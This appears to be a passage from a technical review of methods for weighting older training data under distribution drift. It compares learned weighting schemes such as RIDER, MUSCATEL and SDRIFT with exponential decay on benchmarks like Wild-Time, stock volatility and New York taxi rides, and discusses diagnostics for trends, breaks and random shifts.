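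More data from the same period does not solve this problem. Suppose the company weights two past months so that their weighted average ride duration is as close as possible to the average of one validation month. Suppose also that all three months shift independently and have unlimited data, so that equal weights are best for predicting the next month. The validation month's average falls between the other two only a third of the time. Otherwise, the closest match puts all the weight on one month.

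*DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reduces this risk by learning from many past periods. For share prices, it uses a series of tasks, each with two years of training data followed by a month of test data from between 2011 and 2015. A network is trained to work well across all the tasks, setting the weights of the past examples from a summary of the two years. The model fitted with these weights in each task is a linear regression, whose exact solution makes the gradient easy to calculate. The company can then use the weights to train any other model.

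Li and colleagues also tested the method on electricity demand. With LightGBM, the average absolute error on a normalised scale was 0.188 for equal weights, 0.184 for exponential decay and 0.162 for the learned weights. With a recurrent neural network, the improvement over exponential decay was much smaller, with the error falling from 0.128 to 0.125. They acknowledge that the method assumes a fixed pattern of drift, which may not hold if the data start to change at a different pace. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of share prices, takes a simpler approach and selects the training months explicitly.

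*Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (Bohne, Petrulionyte et al., 2026) presents a method that keeps adjusting the weights as new data arrive. The gradient from a single batch is noisy, so the method averages the latest w gradients. A larger w reduces the noise but includes older gradients that reflect earlier conditions, so tuning the weights involves the same trade-off between noise and staleness as training the model. The paper's guarantee limits the total size of the averaged gradients over time, not the prediction error. In a simulated regression, raising w from 5 to 500 reduced a similar measure, but this is weak evidence of better predictions because averaging shrinks noisy gradients even if predictions don't improve.

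*Learning to Forget* (2026) also uses gradients, but it learns a separate forgetting rate for each model parameter instead of weighting examples.

*Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that a network that weights training data for language models can also get worse the longer it trains. The objective the paper criticises gives each example a value, based on how much validation data help a model to fit it, and maximises the weighted average of these values. If three examples have values of 3, 2 and 1, equal weights give an average of 2, but putting all the weight on the first gives 3. Training therefore pushes most weights towards zero. In a test on a mix of mathematics problems and unsafe examples, the network's accuracy in picking out the unsafe ones rose, then fell to about 60%. When Du and colleagues instead trained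 the network to predict each example's value, accuracy reached 98% on new examples.

Their proof assumes the values stay fixed. MUSCATEL keeps training its model as the weights change, so a weighting that leaves too few effective examples should eventually raise the validation loss. The alternating updates may be slow to reflect this increase, because each one accounts for only the next step.

There is also no formula for the error of a model trained with such weights. The formula from the random shift model applies only if all examples in a period have the same weight, and Awasthi and colleagues' main theorem holds only if the weights are fixed in advance. Brock and Nagler's guarantee allows tuning but would be much weaker for a scorer with thousands of parameters than for a single half-life. The company therefore has to compare MUSCATEL with simple decay on data that neither method has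 used. If it trains on rides up to May and tunes the scorer on rides from June, July is the first month it can use for a fair comparison.

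## Do learned weights beat the simple schemes in tests?

Learning weights takes more computation and more validation data than fixing them in advance, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting model predicts later data better than pooling, recent-only training and exponential decay would. Exponential decay with a well-tuned half-life should be the hardest of these to beat, because pooling and recent-only training are its extreme cases.

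### Yearbook portraits

Several of the tests use *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark made up of five datasets: yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. In the main test, a model trains on data from before a cut-off date and predicts data from after it. On average across the datasets, performance was 20% lower on the later data. Yao and colleagues tested 13 existing methods, including several for continual learning and for finding features that stay valid over time, and found no substantial improvement over standard training with equal weights.

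The benchmark includes only datasets with gradual shifts and a large drop in performance, so it exaggerates how much drift matters in a typical dataset and contains little evidence about sudden breaks.

The Yearbook task is to predict gender from school portraits, using 33,431 small grey-scale photos from 1930 to 2013. The training data end in 1970, and the score is the average accuracy over the later years. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

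Jeong and colleagues applied RIDER to networks that the Wild-Time team had already trained with 11 methods. They refitted only a small network on top of each, using period weights chosen by validation. The table shows six of the 11 methods. Each figure is the average accuracy in percent over three random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Original training method | Before | After refit with RIDER |
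|---|---|---|
| Standard training, equal weights (ERM) | 80.93 (3.51) | 84.03 (0.83) |
| EWC, which protects parameters that mattered for earlier years | 77.54 (3.92) | 83.13 (1.47) |
| A-GEM, which replays stored examples from earlier years | 81.03 (1.15) | 84.89 (1.16) |
| CORAL, which aligns features across time windows | 75.78 (1.22) | 81.29 (1.20) |
| Fine-tuning on one year after another | 81.91 (1.21) | 82.24 (1.41) |
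| GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst time window | 76.38 (3.71) | 76.19 (1.95) |

Accuracy rose for 10 of the 11 methods, and the average gain across all 11 was 2.8 points. With three seeds, the gain for standard training was only about 1.5 times its standard error, but the gains for A-GEM and CORAL were at least four times theirs.

However, the weights may not be the reason for these gains, because the refit also adds three new hidden layers, trains them from scratch and uses only the latest 10 or 20 periods. Jeong and colleagues don't report the same refit with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the weights. The fine-tuning row is not a substitute for that comparison, because fine-tuning in Wild-Time means updating the network on each year in turn. Equal weights were among the candidates in validation, but the paper does not report which candidate was selected.

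The results weakly suggest that recent data deserved more weight. Fine-tuning already favours the latest years and gained almost nothing from the refit. EWC and A-GEM, which are designed to preserve what the network learned from earlier years, gained 5.6 and 3.9 points. An equally weighted refit would test this explanation, and it would take little compute because the new network is so small.

The test period also runs for 43 years after the training data end. If shifts fade over time, weights that work well for 1971 may be too concentrated for 2013.

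Jeong and colleagues did not run RIDER on the other four Wild-Time datasets. The satellite images needed too much computation, the trained networks for the two text datasets were not public, and those for the hospital records did not match the available data.

### Stock volatility

On financial data, Jeong and colleagues did compare RIDER with tuned exponential decay. They used 15 stock indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225. For every week from January 2006 to December 2012, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the next day's volatility (how much prices fluctuate) from four measures of the current day's. There were three baselines:

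- equal weights on a window of 26 to 78 weeks, with the length chosen by cross-validation;
- equal weights on the latest ten weeks;
- exponential decay, with the window and a half-life of 6, 9 or 12 weeks chosen by cross-validation.

RIDER had a lower squared error than both equal-weight baselines, with p-values below 0.001. Its difference from exponential decay had a p-value of 0.57, which means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time if the two methods were equally good.

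A test on 15 indices can miss a small difference, so this result does not prove that the methods are equally good. The indices also tend to rise and fall together, especially in a crisis like that of 2007 and 2008, so they contain less information than 15 independent datasets would. For the same reason, the small p-values against the other baselines are weaker evidence than they look. None of the equal-weight windows was between 10 and 26 weeks long, and a window of 15 weeks, for example, might have been a stronger baseline.

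Averaged over the target weeks, RIDER's weights for the S&P 500 looked much like exponential decay. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the random shift model could therefore explain why exponential decay works well in practice. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because RIDER could not give an older week more weight than a newer one, and its cap on the latest week's weight came from exponential decay. Averaging can also hide the shape of the individual weights. If RIDER had picked a short window for some target weeks and a long one for others, the average would still fall smoothly with age.

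RIDER was no easier to tune than exponential decay, because it also needed cross-validation to choose a window and a half-life for the cap. The test gives forecasters with similar data no reason to prefer RIDER.

### Taxi rides

For New York taxi rides, RIDER mostly left out December 2020, the pandemic year, and gave similar weights to December 2019 and December 2021. Jeong and colleagues tested it on rides in Manhattan and Brooklyn from 15 to 31 December 2022. They drew 10,000 rides from each month, estimated the weights, trained XGBoost (a model made of many decision trees) with its default settings, and measured its squared error on the target rides. They repeated this 100 times with new samples. RIDER had a lower error than pooling, training on December 2021 alone, and a version of RIDER that compared years by trip distance instead of speed (p < 0.00001 for all three comparisons). The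 last result suggests that test functions should include the outcome when travel times change.

These p-values show only that the result does not depend on which rides were sampled. Every sample came from the same three Decembers and had the same target, so the test covers only one case of drift and can't show how often RIDER would win in other years.

The baselines did not include exponential decay, which would probably have done worse than RIDER because no half-life can leave out only the middle year. A stronger baseline would be to leave out 2020 by hand because of the pandemic and weight 2019 and 2021 equally. Those weights are so close to RIDER's that the two models would probably have had nearly the same error. RIDER is more useful when nobody knows in advance which periods were unusual.

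### Geotagged photos

The largest test is Jain and Shenoy's for MUSCATEL, with 39 million photos taken between 2004 and 2014. The model has to place each photo in one of 712 regions of the world. After the 20 million photos used to train the model and its scorer, the remaining 19 million cover five years of testing. The table shows accuracy in percent. (The caption in the paper calls these figures error rates, but the text treats higher values as better.)

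| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.9 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| RHO-loss | 47.2 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| MUSCATEL | 49.1 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

MUSCATEL's lead over equal weights grew from 3.2 points in the first year to 6.2 points in the fifth. RHO-loss was the best of three other methods that select or weight examples without using their age. It trains on the examples that should most reduce the loss on held-out data. It beat equal weights by 2.3 points in the fifth year, so choosing examples well can help even if the method ignores time.

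Jain and Shenoy found the same when they removed age from their method, MUSCATEL. A scorer given only the photo still did better than equal weights, though it may have worked partly by recognising old photos. MUSCATEL's lead therefore doesn't come only from reducing the weight of old data at the right rate.

Exponential decay with a single rate did better than equal weights but worse than the full method, though this comparison appears only as a plot. Weights that fall linearly with age did somewhat worse than exponential decay. Jain and Shenoy attribute most of the full method's lead over a single decay rate to differences between photos of the same age.

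MUSCATEL may have had an advantage because its scorer was trained on photos from the six months just before the test period, the most relevant data available. Jain and Shenoy do not describe adding these photos to the equally weighted model's training data, as a company would do in practice. Two million recent photos among 20 million would probably not close a gap of three to six points, but they could narrow it.

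How much a company would gain also depends on how often it retrains. If it replaces its model every few months, the relevant lead is the one in the first year rather than the fifth. Jain and Shenoy also kept updating the equally weighted model on new photos as they arrived. This made it competitive with a MUSCATEL model that they didn't update, but a MUSCATEL model with the same updates did better still.

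### MUSCATEL on Wild-Time

Jain and Shenoy also tested MUSCATEL on all five Wild-Time datasets. In the table, "earlier" means held-out data from the training years and "later" means data from after the cut-off. The last column shows the best result on later data among the five other methods they list.

| Dataset | Equal weights, earlier | MUSCATEL, earlier | Equal weights, later | MUSCATEL, later | Best other, later |
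|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 97.99 | 98.13 | 79.50 | 82.78 | 83.65 |
| Satellite images | 58.07 | 59.87 | 54.07 | 56.95 | 53.67 |
| Hospital records | 71.30 | 72.80 | 61.33 | 64.12 | 58.82 |
| News headlines | 79.40 | 81.56 | 70.42 | 73.12 | 71.18 |
| Research papers | 53.78 | 55.89 | 45.94 | 49.57 | 47.82 |

MUSCATEL beat equal weights by 2.7 to 3.6 points on later data. On the portraits, it did worse than LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples and reached 83.65% in Jain and Shenoy's table, although they write that MUSCATEL beats all the baselines.

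MUSCATEL also did better on the earlier data, and on four of the datasets this gain was more than half as large as the gain on later data. Weights that discount the past should normally reduce accuracy on it, as they did on the geotagged photos. Jain and Shenoy conclude that the method learns features that stay valid over time. But they took the baseline figures from the Wild-Time paper rather than rerunning those methods, so differences in training could also have raised MUSCATEL's scores on both earlier and later data. A row for exponential decay would have helped to show which explanation is right, but the table doesn't include one.

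RIDER's 84.03%, LISA's 83.65% and MUSCATEL's 82.78% accuracies on the portraits are too close to rank the methods. The equally weighted baseline scores 80.93% in one paper and 79.50% in the other, and its accuracy varies by several points between random seeds.

### SDRIFT and periods that are not in order

SDRIFT needs labelled examples from the target period, so Awasthi and colleagues compared it with a model trained on the target examples alone. They used five regression and four classification tasks, each with ten random splits of the target data. Their exponential decay baseline gives all examples in a past segment the same weight, and they chose the decay rate by cross-validation. Jain and Shenoy later tested MUSCATEL on the regression tasks.

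In the next table, training on the target examples alone would score 1. The first five rows show squared error, where lower is better, and the last four show accuracy, where higher is better.

| Task | Segments | Exponential decay | SDRIFT | MUSCATEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | Calendar months | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flight delays | Hours of the day | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gas sensors | Batches of measurements | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
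| Sharing of news articles | Days of the week | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Road traffic | Hours of the day | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| STAGGER (simulated) | Four abrupt regimes | 1.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Electricity prices | Two-month periods | 1.09 | 1.13 | – |
| Room occupancy | Hours of the day | 1.02 | 1.02 | – |
| Income | Levels of education | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |

SDRIFT did better than exponential decay on eight tasks and equally well on room occupancy. On flight delays, gas sensors, traffic and electricity prices, the difference was larger than either method's standard deviation across the ten splits. On room occupancy, a statistical time-series model with explicit components for trend and season did better than both, scoring 1.07.

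Most of these tasks do not involve data going out of date. For the room data, the target is the hour starting at eight in the morning, and the past segments are the other hours of the day. For the income data, the target is people who left school after tenth grade, and the "past" is people with other levels of education. Exponential decay makes sense when older data are less relevant, but there is no particular reason to apply it to levels of education. SDRIFT's success on such tasks shows that it can find similar groups, but not that it weights past months better than exponential decay would.

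The clearest example of a forecaster's problem is predicting whether the electricity price in the Australian state of New South Wales will be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The segments are two-month periods from 1996 to 1998, and the target is the latest one. SDRIFT was about 4% more accurate than exponential decay, in relative terms. A method that adapts from several sources using unlabelled target data came within 1% of SDRIFT's accuracy.

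SDRIFT's most striking result was on the gas sensor data, where its error was less than half that of exponential decay. But two older methods had errors of only 0.45 and 0.42, even though they give every batch the same total weight. They reweight the examples within each batch so that the inputs resemble those of the target. Discounting dissimilar batches can therefore explain only a small part of SDRIFT's advantage.

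Awasthi and colleagues also tuned the exponential decay baseline very coarsely, choosing its base from the whole numbers 1 to 10. If each step back in time divides the weight by the base, a base of 1 gives equal weights and a base of 2 gives a half-life of one segment, with no options in between. On the electricity data, the slowest decay available then had a half-life of two months, although half a year or a year might have worked better. So the comparison shows that SDRIFT can beat equal weights and very fast decay, but not that it can beat a well-tuned half-life. The same applies to MUSCATEL's results on the five regression tasks, because Jain and Shenoy reused these baseline figures.

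### Where these tasks stand in 2026

Newer work on the portraits by Holzinger and Colletti shows that results depend heavily on the choice of model. They trained 12 networks from scratch on the pooled history up to each year and tested them on every later year. They also tested nine large pretrained image models, training only a final linear layer for each. The table shows the average accuracy on later years for two of the cut-off years.

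| Type of model | Trained up to 1944 | Trained up to 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 80.3 | 87.1 |
| Residual networks | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Fully connected networks | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| Vision transformers | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| Pretrained models, kept fixed | 67.2 | 70.6 |

The best and worst types differ by about 15 to 17 points, whereas weighting gained about three points in the tests on these portraits. The best network's accuracy on later years was 79.0%, averaged over all cut-offs from 1905 onwards. This average includes models trained on very few early portraits, so it is not comparable with results for Wild-Time's split at 1970.

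Pooling does very well when the training cut-off is late. The best network trained up to 1978 classified 91.4% of later portraits correctly, and the best one trained up to 2012 reached 98.2% on those from 2013. The large losses in accuracy on this dataset come mainly from predicting decades ahead. If the model were retrained every year, there would be much less error for weights to reduce.

Outdated training data causes only part of the lost accuracy. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that later data can simply be harder to classify, even for a model trained on them. In a plot of the portraits by decade, starting with 1955 to 1964, male and female students form separate clusters at first, then overlap more and more.

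Iovine and colleagues therefore divide an old model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. Suppose the old model scores 98% on its own years and 80% on a later one. If a model trained on the later year scores 90% there, only 10 of the 18 lost points come from the old model being out of date, and better weights on old data could recover at most about 10 points. But the newer model has its own sampling error. Yearbook has only about 400 portraits a year, so a model trained on one year may score well below what is possible.

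The portraits don't seem to get steadily harder, though. Holzinger and Colletti's best network trained up to 1978 scored 85.9% on held-out portraits from 1978 and 91.4% on those from later years. Some portraits from the 1970s may have been unusually hard to tell apart, perhaps because of the hairstyles of the time. If so, the latest training years would not be the best guide to later decades, and neither exponential decay nor recent-only training would be a good choice for a model trained up to that point.

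Results for text vary more. Holzinger and Colletti also predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews and the subjects of research papers. The error on later reviews was 5% to 18% higher than on reviews from the same period as the latest training data. For research papers, most models lost only about three points on a scale where random ranking scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. All the models relied on pretrained language models, which already recognise most topics. These language models may have learned from text written after the cut-off date, so the tests can understate the drift a company would face when predicting the future.

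Every model in the study pools its training data, so the study can't show whether weights would have helped. It does suggest that a company with a weak model should improve the model before trying to learn weights.

### The record against tuned exponential decay

The next table shows which simple schemes each method has beaten. "Latest data" includes short windows and, for SDRIFT, training on the target examples alone.

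| Test | Equal weights | Latest data | Tuned exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDER, portraits | Unclear, no equally weighted refit | Not compared | Not compared |
| RIDER, stock indices | Beaten | Beaten | No clear difference |
| RIDER, taxi rides | Beaten, one target month | Beaten, one target month | Not compared |
| MUSCATEL, geotagged photos | Beaten | Not compared | Beaten |
| MUSCATEL, Wild-Time | Beaten, with copied baselines | Not compared | Not compared |
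| MUSCATEL, five regression tasks | Not compared separately | Beaten | Beaten, but few decay rates |
| SDRIFT, nine tasks | Not compared separately | Beaten | Beaten on eight, but few decay rates |

MUSCATEL's result on the photos is the strongest evidence that learned weights beat exponential decay, because the dataset is large and the periods are in their real order. Bennett and Clarkson's three-parameter weights and the weights that Li and colleagues learned from many past tasks also beat a single decay rate in their tests.

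Learned weights show the clearest gains where no half-life gives suitable weights. On the photos, the best weight differs between examples of the same age, and in the taxi data, the middle year was unlike the other years. For the stock indices, Jeong and colleagues required weights that never rise with age and are the same for all examples within a week. Exponential decay with a tuned half-life did just as well there as the learned weights.

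## When do random shifts fail to describe the data, and what then?

The random shift model assumes that periods differ because of many small, independent changes. Trends, tolls and seasons don't fit this assumption, so the company should check the model against its own records before relying on the weights.

### Evidence for random shifts

Jeong and Rothenhäusler take their main example from GTEx, a collection of gene-activity measurements from 450 donors and 44 tissues. They treated each tissue as a separate dataset and picked 1,000 pairs of genes at random. For each pair, they averaged the standardised product of the two genes' activity levels within each tissue. They then plotted the 1,000 averages from one tissue against those from another. For some pairs of tissues the points fell close to a line, with an R² of 0.708 in one case, but for another pair R² was only 0.017.

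The random shift model predicts such lines because, under the model, a single correlation describes how any two datasets are related, whichever average we look at. The two R² values correspond to correlations of 0.84 and 0.13. But similar distributions have similar averages under almost any model, so the lines alone are weak evidence. The model also makes the stricter prediction that the standardised gaps between two datasets follow a normal distribution, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler found this too when they compared other tissues with the brain cortex.

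Replication studies provide a broader test of the model. Teams at different sites follow the same protocol, so many of the differences between their data come from small chance variations in recruitment and procedure. According to Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), *Beyond Reweighting* assessed the model across 650 studies and 65 sites. Jin and Rothenhäusler report that, in several such analyses, the differences that remained after adjusting for participants' characteristics had no persistent direction.

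None of these datasets consists of successive periods. Replication studies are also a favourable case for the model, because a shared protocol removes many of the large, one-sided changes that a taxi company faces. For changes over time, Jeong and Rothenhäusler cite the work on placing asylum seekers, which is much less evidence than there is for sites and tissues.

### How to read a diagnostic plot

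The company can test the model by comparing two past months:

1. Choose several dozen test functions, including some that depend on the outcome, such as the average duration in each neighbourhood. Rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance.
2. For each test function, take the difference between the two monthly averages and divide it by √(1/n_1 + 1/n_2), where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of rides. This is the standard error if nothing has changed.
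3. Sort the results and plot them against the values we would expect from the same number of sorted draws from a standard normal distribution. This is a QQ plot.

Without drift, the points lie near a line with a slope of 1. Random shifts make the line steeper but keep it straight. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) found roughly this pattern in five years of daily sales of 50 items when they compared one store with others in the same dataset.

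The slope also shows how long shifts last. If the cell weights follow an AR(1) process and each month has n rides, the squared slope for two months that are h months apart is about

1 + (1 − φ^h)·n/m.

With 2,000 rides a month, m = 400 and φ = 0.8, the slope is 1.41 for neighbouring months, 2.17 for months half a year apart and 2.38 for months a year apart. If shifts don't last, it is 2.45 at every distance. A steep line is therefore a reason to discount old data only if it gets steeper as the months get further apart. With 50 test functions, the slope has a relative standard error of about 10%, so the company should average over several pairs of months before comparing distances.

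Departures from a straight line suggest systematic change. With 50 test functions and a slope of 2.45, the largest gap is typically about 5.5, so a gap of 15 needs another explanation. Jin and Rothenhäusler divide each gap by the size that sampling and random shift would produce together, and flag the model if the largest result exceeds a threshold (2.81 for 10 test functions, 3.29 for 50). If the test functions are average speeds on separate routes, a toll that speeds up every route by a similar amount may not produce any outliers. It moves the whole line up instead, so the company should also check that the line passes through zero.

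Jeong and Rothenhäusler add a second plot for use after fitting the weights. For each test function, it shows the remaining gap against the function's weighted average, and any visible pattern means the weights have missed something. Neither plot showed a problem in the gene data.

Knowing the strength of the shifts also helps in choosing a model. In *Random Unbiased Perturbations in Nonparametric Regression*, Lyubarskaja and Rothenhäusler (2025) show that random shifts in the outcomes for given inputs reduce the effective sample size from n to n/(1 + n·τ), where τ is the strength of the shift. With τ = 1/400, a month of 2,000 rides has an effective size of 333, and a month of a million has one of 400. A company that ignores this will fit too much detail. If it smooths a curve over distance by averaging rides of similar length, the best range of distances to average over is nearly five times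 as wide for 400 rides as for a million.

### Trends, breaks and seasons

Weights that are non-negative and sum to one can only mix past distributions. Suppose an average rises by v in every period. Its value k periods ago was k·v below the target, so the weighted average lags by

v·(1·β_1 + 2·β_2 + … + K·β_K),

which is v times the average age of the data. The youngest data have an age of 1, so the lag is at least v under any choice of weights.

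The next table shows how this affects the choice between schemes. It gives each scheme's expected squared error for next month's average ride duration. Average durations shift independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.4 minutes, and every month has ample data. In the last column, durations also rise by 0.1 minutes a month.

| Forecast from | No trend | Rising trend |
|---|---|---|
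| Latest month | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Latest 3 months, equal weights | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Latest 12 months, equal weights | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Straight line through 12 months | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With a trend of six seconds a month, the best scheme becomes the worst. The straight line avoids the lag because its forecast is a weighted average with some negative weights. The latest month gets a weight of 0.33 and the oldest −0.17, which makes the weighted average age zero. The forecast is also noisier, because these weights leave an effective number of only 2.6 months. If there is no trend, fitting one raises the error from 0.17 to 0.22.

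Abrupt breaks violate a different assumption, that the similarity of two periods depends only on the time between them. Suppose the company had learned by the end of 2024 that equal weights on the previous twelve months suited its data. When it predicts April 2025, nine of those months predate the New York toll. On a route where the toll cut the average ride from 20 minutes to 18, the forecast is 1.5 minutes too high, which adds 2.25 to a squared error that used to be 0.17.

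The break also distorts the weights the company learns afterwards. Errors in the months soon after the toll are so large that they dominate the regression on test functions and shift weight towards the newest data. The company may then keep discounting old data too quickly after conditions have settled.

When data is seasonal, last December can be a better guide to this December than November is, but exponential decay with a half-life of two months gives last December only 2% of November's weight. Allowing a separate weight for each age of data can put more weight on data from a year ago, provided the history covers several years.

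### Stale labels and moving features

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, compared two ways old data can mislead. They took a dataset of 178 wines, each with 13 measurements and one of three classes, and divided it into five artificial periods. In one test, examples from older periods were more likely to have a wrong class label, as when expert knowledge goes out of date. In the other, they kept the labels the same but moved the measurements further from their original values with each older period.

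Their method scores each example by its consistency with the rest of the data and by simulated ratings of whoever supplied it. The version with age weights also multiplies the score by e^(−0.1·age). The table shows the percent error for the test with stale labels, averaged over 30 trials.

| Rate of label drift | Without age weights | With age weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
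| 0.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| 0.4 | 19.8 | 20.2 |

Age weights helped at only one of the five rates. When the features drifted instead, age weights raised the error by 0.1 to 1.2 points at every strength of drift. Zahn and colleagues conclude that age weights are useful when labels are outdated but not when features drift, because feature drift doesn't make the labels wrong.

The evidence for this is weak. In Zahn and colleagues' main test, an error of 12.4% had a 95% margin of 1.3 points over 100 trials, which suggests a margin of about 2.4 points over 30 trials. The gain of 1.8 points could therefore be chance, unless the two versions faced the same random splits and their errors rose and fell together. The weights also varied little, as the oldest wines had 67% of the weight of the newest. The test is only loosely related to weighted training, because Zahn and colleagues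 deliberately mislabelled 30% of the examples and used the scores to keep the top 70%.

Shifting the measurements while keeping the labels also changes the relationship between them. If old taxi meters overstated every distance by 10%, the old records would pair each recorded distance with too short a duration. A model trained on them would underestimate how long new rides take, and giving the old records less weight could help. In the wine data, the shifts may have been too small to move many wines across the boundary between classes.

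### Removing predictable change first

Since Jeong and colleagues intend their weights only for the shifts that other adjustments leave behind, the company should make those adjustments first:

1. Fit the predictable part of the durations: a trend, an effect for each month of the year and a step for each known break.
2. Subtract it from the past durations.
3. Use what remains to choose the period weights and train the model.
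4. Add the predictable part for the target month back to the model's predictions.

The adjustment doesn't have to be exact. Since the toll, rides inside the zone take about 10% less time, so the company can multiply the old durations by 0.9. If the adjusted durations are off by 0.2 minutes on the route above, the twelve-month forecast is off by 0.15 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes without the adjustment.

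Adding the date as an input is a simpler option for a linear model. It doesn't work for decision trees, because a tree treats every date after its last split alike and can't continue a trend into the next month. Subtracting the trend first solves this problem. The company should then repeat the QQ plot on the adjusted data, because a straight line there is stronger evidence of random shifts than one in the raw data.

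### Combining systematic and random shifts

Often nobody knows in advance which changes are systematic. Jin and Rothenhäusler model a shift as the product of a fixed change in how common certain inputs are and a random cell weight. They use the model to estimate the average outcome in a target population for which only the inputs are available.

Their first estimator assumes that all shifts are random. Let Q(X) be the duration that a model trained on old rides predicts. The estimate is

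average of Y − Q(X) on old rides + α·(average of Q on old rides) + (1 − α)·(average of Q on new rides),

where the best α is (1/n_t) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t). Here n_s and n_t are the numbers of old and new rides, and δ² is the variance that the random shift adds. With 2,000 old rides, 200 new ones and δ² = 1/400, α is 0.625. If the model predicts an average of 18.4 minutes for the old rides and 19.0 for the new ones, and its errors on the old rides average zero, the estimate is 18.6 minutes. With 2,000 new rides α falls to 0.14 and the estimate rises to 18.9, because the difference in inputs is then less likely to be sampling noise.

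The hybrid estimator also corrects for the inputs that shift systematically. It has the form

average of w(X)·(Y − m(X)) on old rides + average of m(X) on new rides.

The weight w(X) makes values of the systematic inputs as common among the old rides as in the target. The prediction m(X) mixes two models, one that uses all inputs and one that uses only the systematic ones. The first model counts for more when there are more new rides or the random shift is stronger. Jin and Rothenhäusler can find the systematic inputs by repeatedly applying the rule for flagging large gaps, each time moving the input with the largest gap into the systematic group, until no gap exceeds the threshold.

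They tested both estimators on pairs of sites from three collections of data:

- In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories repeated the same experiments on ten hypotheses. Compared with a standard method that reweights for all differences in inputs, the random-shift estimator reduced the root mean squared error by up to 40% on one hypothesis.
- In a collection whose organisers had deliberately chosen different groups of participants, the hybrid estimator usually had the lowest error. In the examples they show, the remaining gaps were close to normal after the systematic correction.
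- For the share of people with an income above $50,000 in each American state, both estimators did better than reweighting, but their 95% intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York.

The random-shift estimator came close to the hybrid one even on the deliberately varied groups, so modeling the systematic part exactly may matter less than allowing for random shift at all. However, none of the three collections is ordered in time, and the estimators predict an average instead of training a model. The theory also assumes the systematic inputs are known, but in practice the company would usually choose them by looking at the data.

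### Using summaries from the target period

Sometimes totals or averages for the target period arrive before the individual records. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) give the example of a retail chain that has detailed sales records from one of its own stores but only summary reports from its franchises. Their method, SAGE, trains a model on the detailed records and then takes a single step towards the target, in a direction it estimates from the summaries.

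The difficult part is the length of the step, which the chain has to calculate because it has no individual target records for validation. For a single average, the best step covers a fraction

(1/n_s + δ²) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)

of the gap between source and target. With 2,000 source records, a target summary based on 200 records and δ² = 1/400, this is 0.375. Somebody who ignored the shift would set δ² to zero and move only 9% of the way. Under the random shift model, any step shorter than twice the best one reduces the expected excess risk, at least in large samples, so the estimate of δ² need not be precise.

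In large samples, a full step is equivalent to entropy balancing, a standard method that reweights the source records until their averages match the target summaries. When the summaries come from few records, a full step fits their noise too closely. On the store data, SAGE did better than a step that ignored the shift and almost as well as a step chosen with the test data.

Unlike period weights, such a step can take a model beyond anything in the past data, so it can reduce the lag under a trend. With equal weights on twelve months and a trend of 0.1 minutes a month, the lag is 0.65 minutes. A step of 0.375 reduces it to 0.41 minutes. But the company can take the step only after the target period has begun.

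### Extrapolating instead of averaging

Methods for temporal domain generalisation try to predict the next change instead of averaging over past ones. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task, one where the model only has to work in the next period and one where the method has to produce suitable model parameters for any future date.

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Non-stationary Domain Generalization*, assume that some mechanism turns each period's distribution into the next. Their method learns features that stay the same between neighbouring periods but can change over longer stretches, and it continues this sequence of features into future periods. They also cite earlier work in which existing generalisation methods predicted future clinical data no better than standard training.

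Extrapolation works well when the change follows a simple path. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), two interlocking clouds of points rotate by 18° each period. The paper's method trains on 15 periods and predicts the next five. The last training period is 18° behind the first test period and 90° behind the last, so no mixture of past periods can match the test data. The method classified over 97% of the test points correctly. On rotated images of handwritten digits, its error was less than half that of the best competing method.

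Real data rarely follow such a known and steady path. Extrapolating a path is also harder with a large model, which has a very large number of parameters to predict from few past periods. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) studies this task for models with 70 million to 770 million parameters, using saved versions of each model from earlier dates. One approach it discusses, Time Vectors, splits a language model's parameters into a part that changes over time and a part fixed for the task.

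*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) combines the two ideas. It forecasts where the future period will lie relative to past ones, then averages the past models, giving more weight to those closer to that position. This can favour an old model if conditions seem to be returning to those of its period. But if the averaging weights are non-negative, the averaged parameters can't move beyond the range of the past models.

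### Judging data before collecting them

Outcomes often cost more to collect than inputs. A company with years of unlabelled records may have to decide which months to label first. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025) show how to estimate the value of a dataset before anyone has collected its outcomes.

The data usefulness coefficient is the proportion of the excess risk that an additional dataset would remove. For one current dataset and one candidate, the company can estimate it from the average of each standardised feature. The company subtracts the current data's averages from the target's, and then from the candidate's, which gives two vectors of differences. The estimate is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

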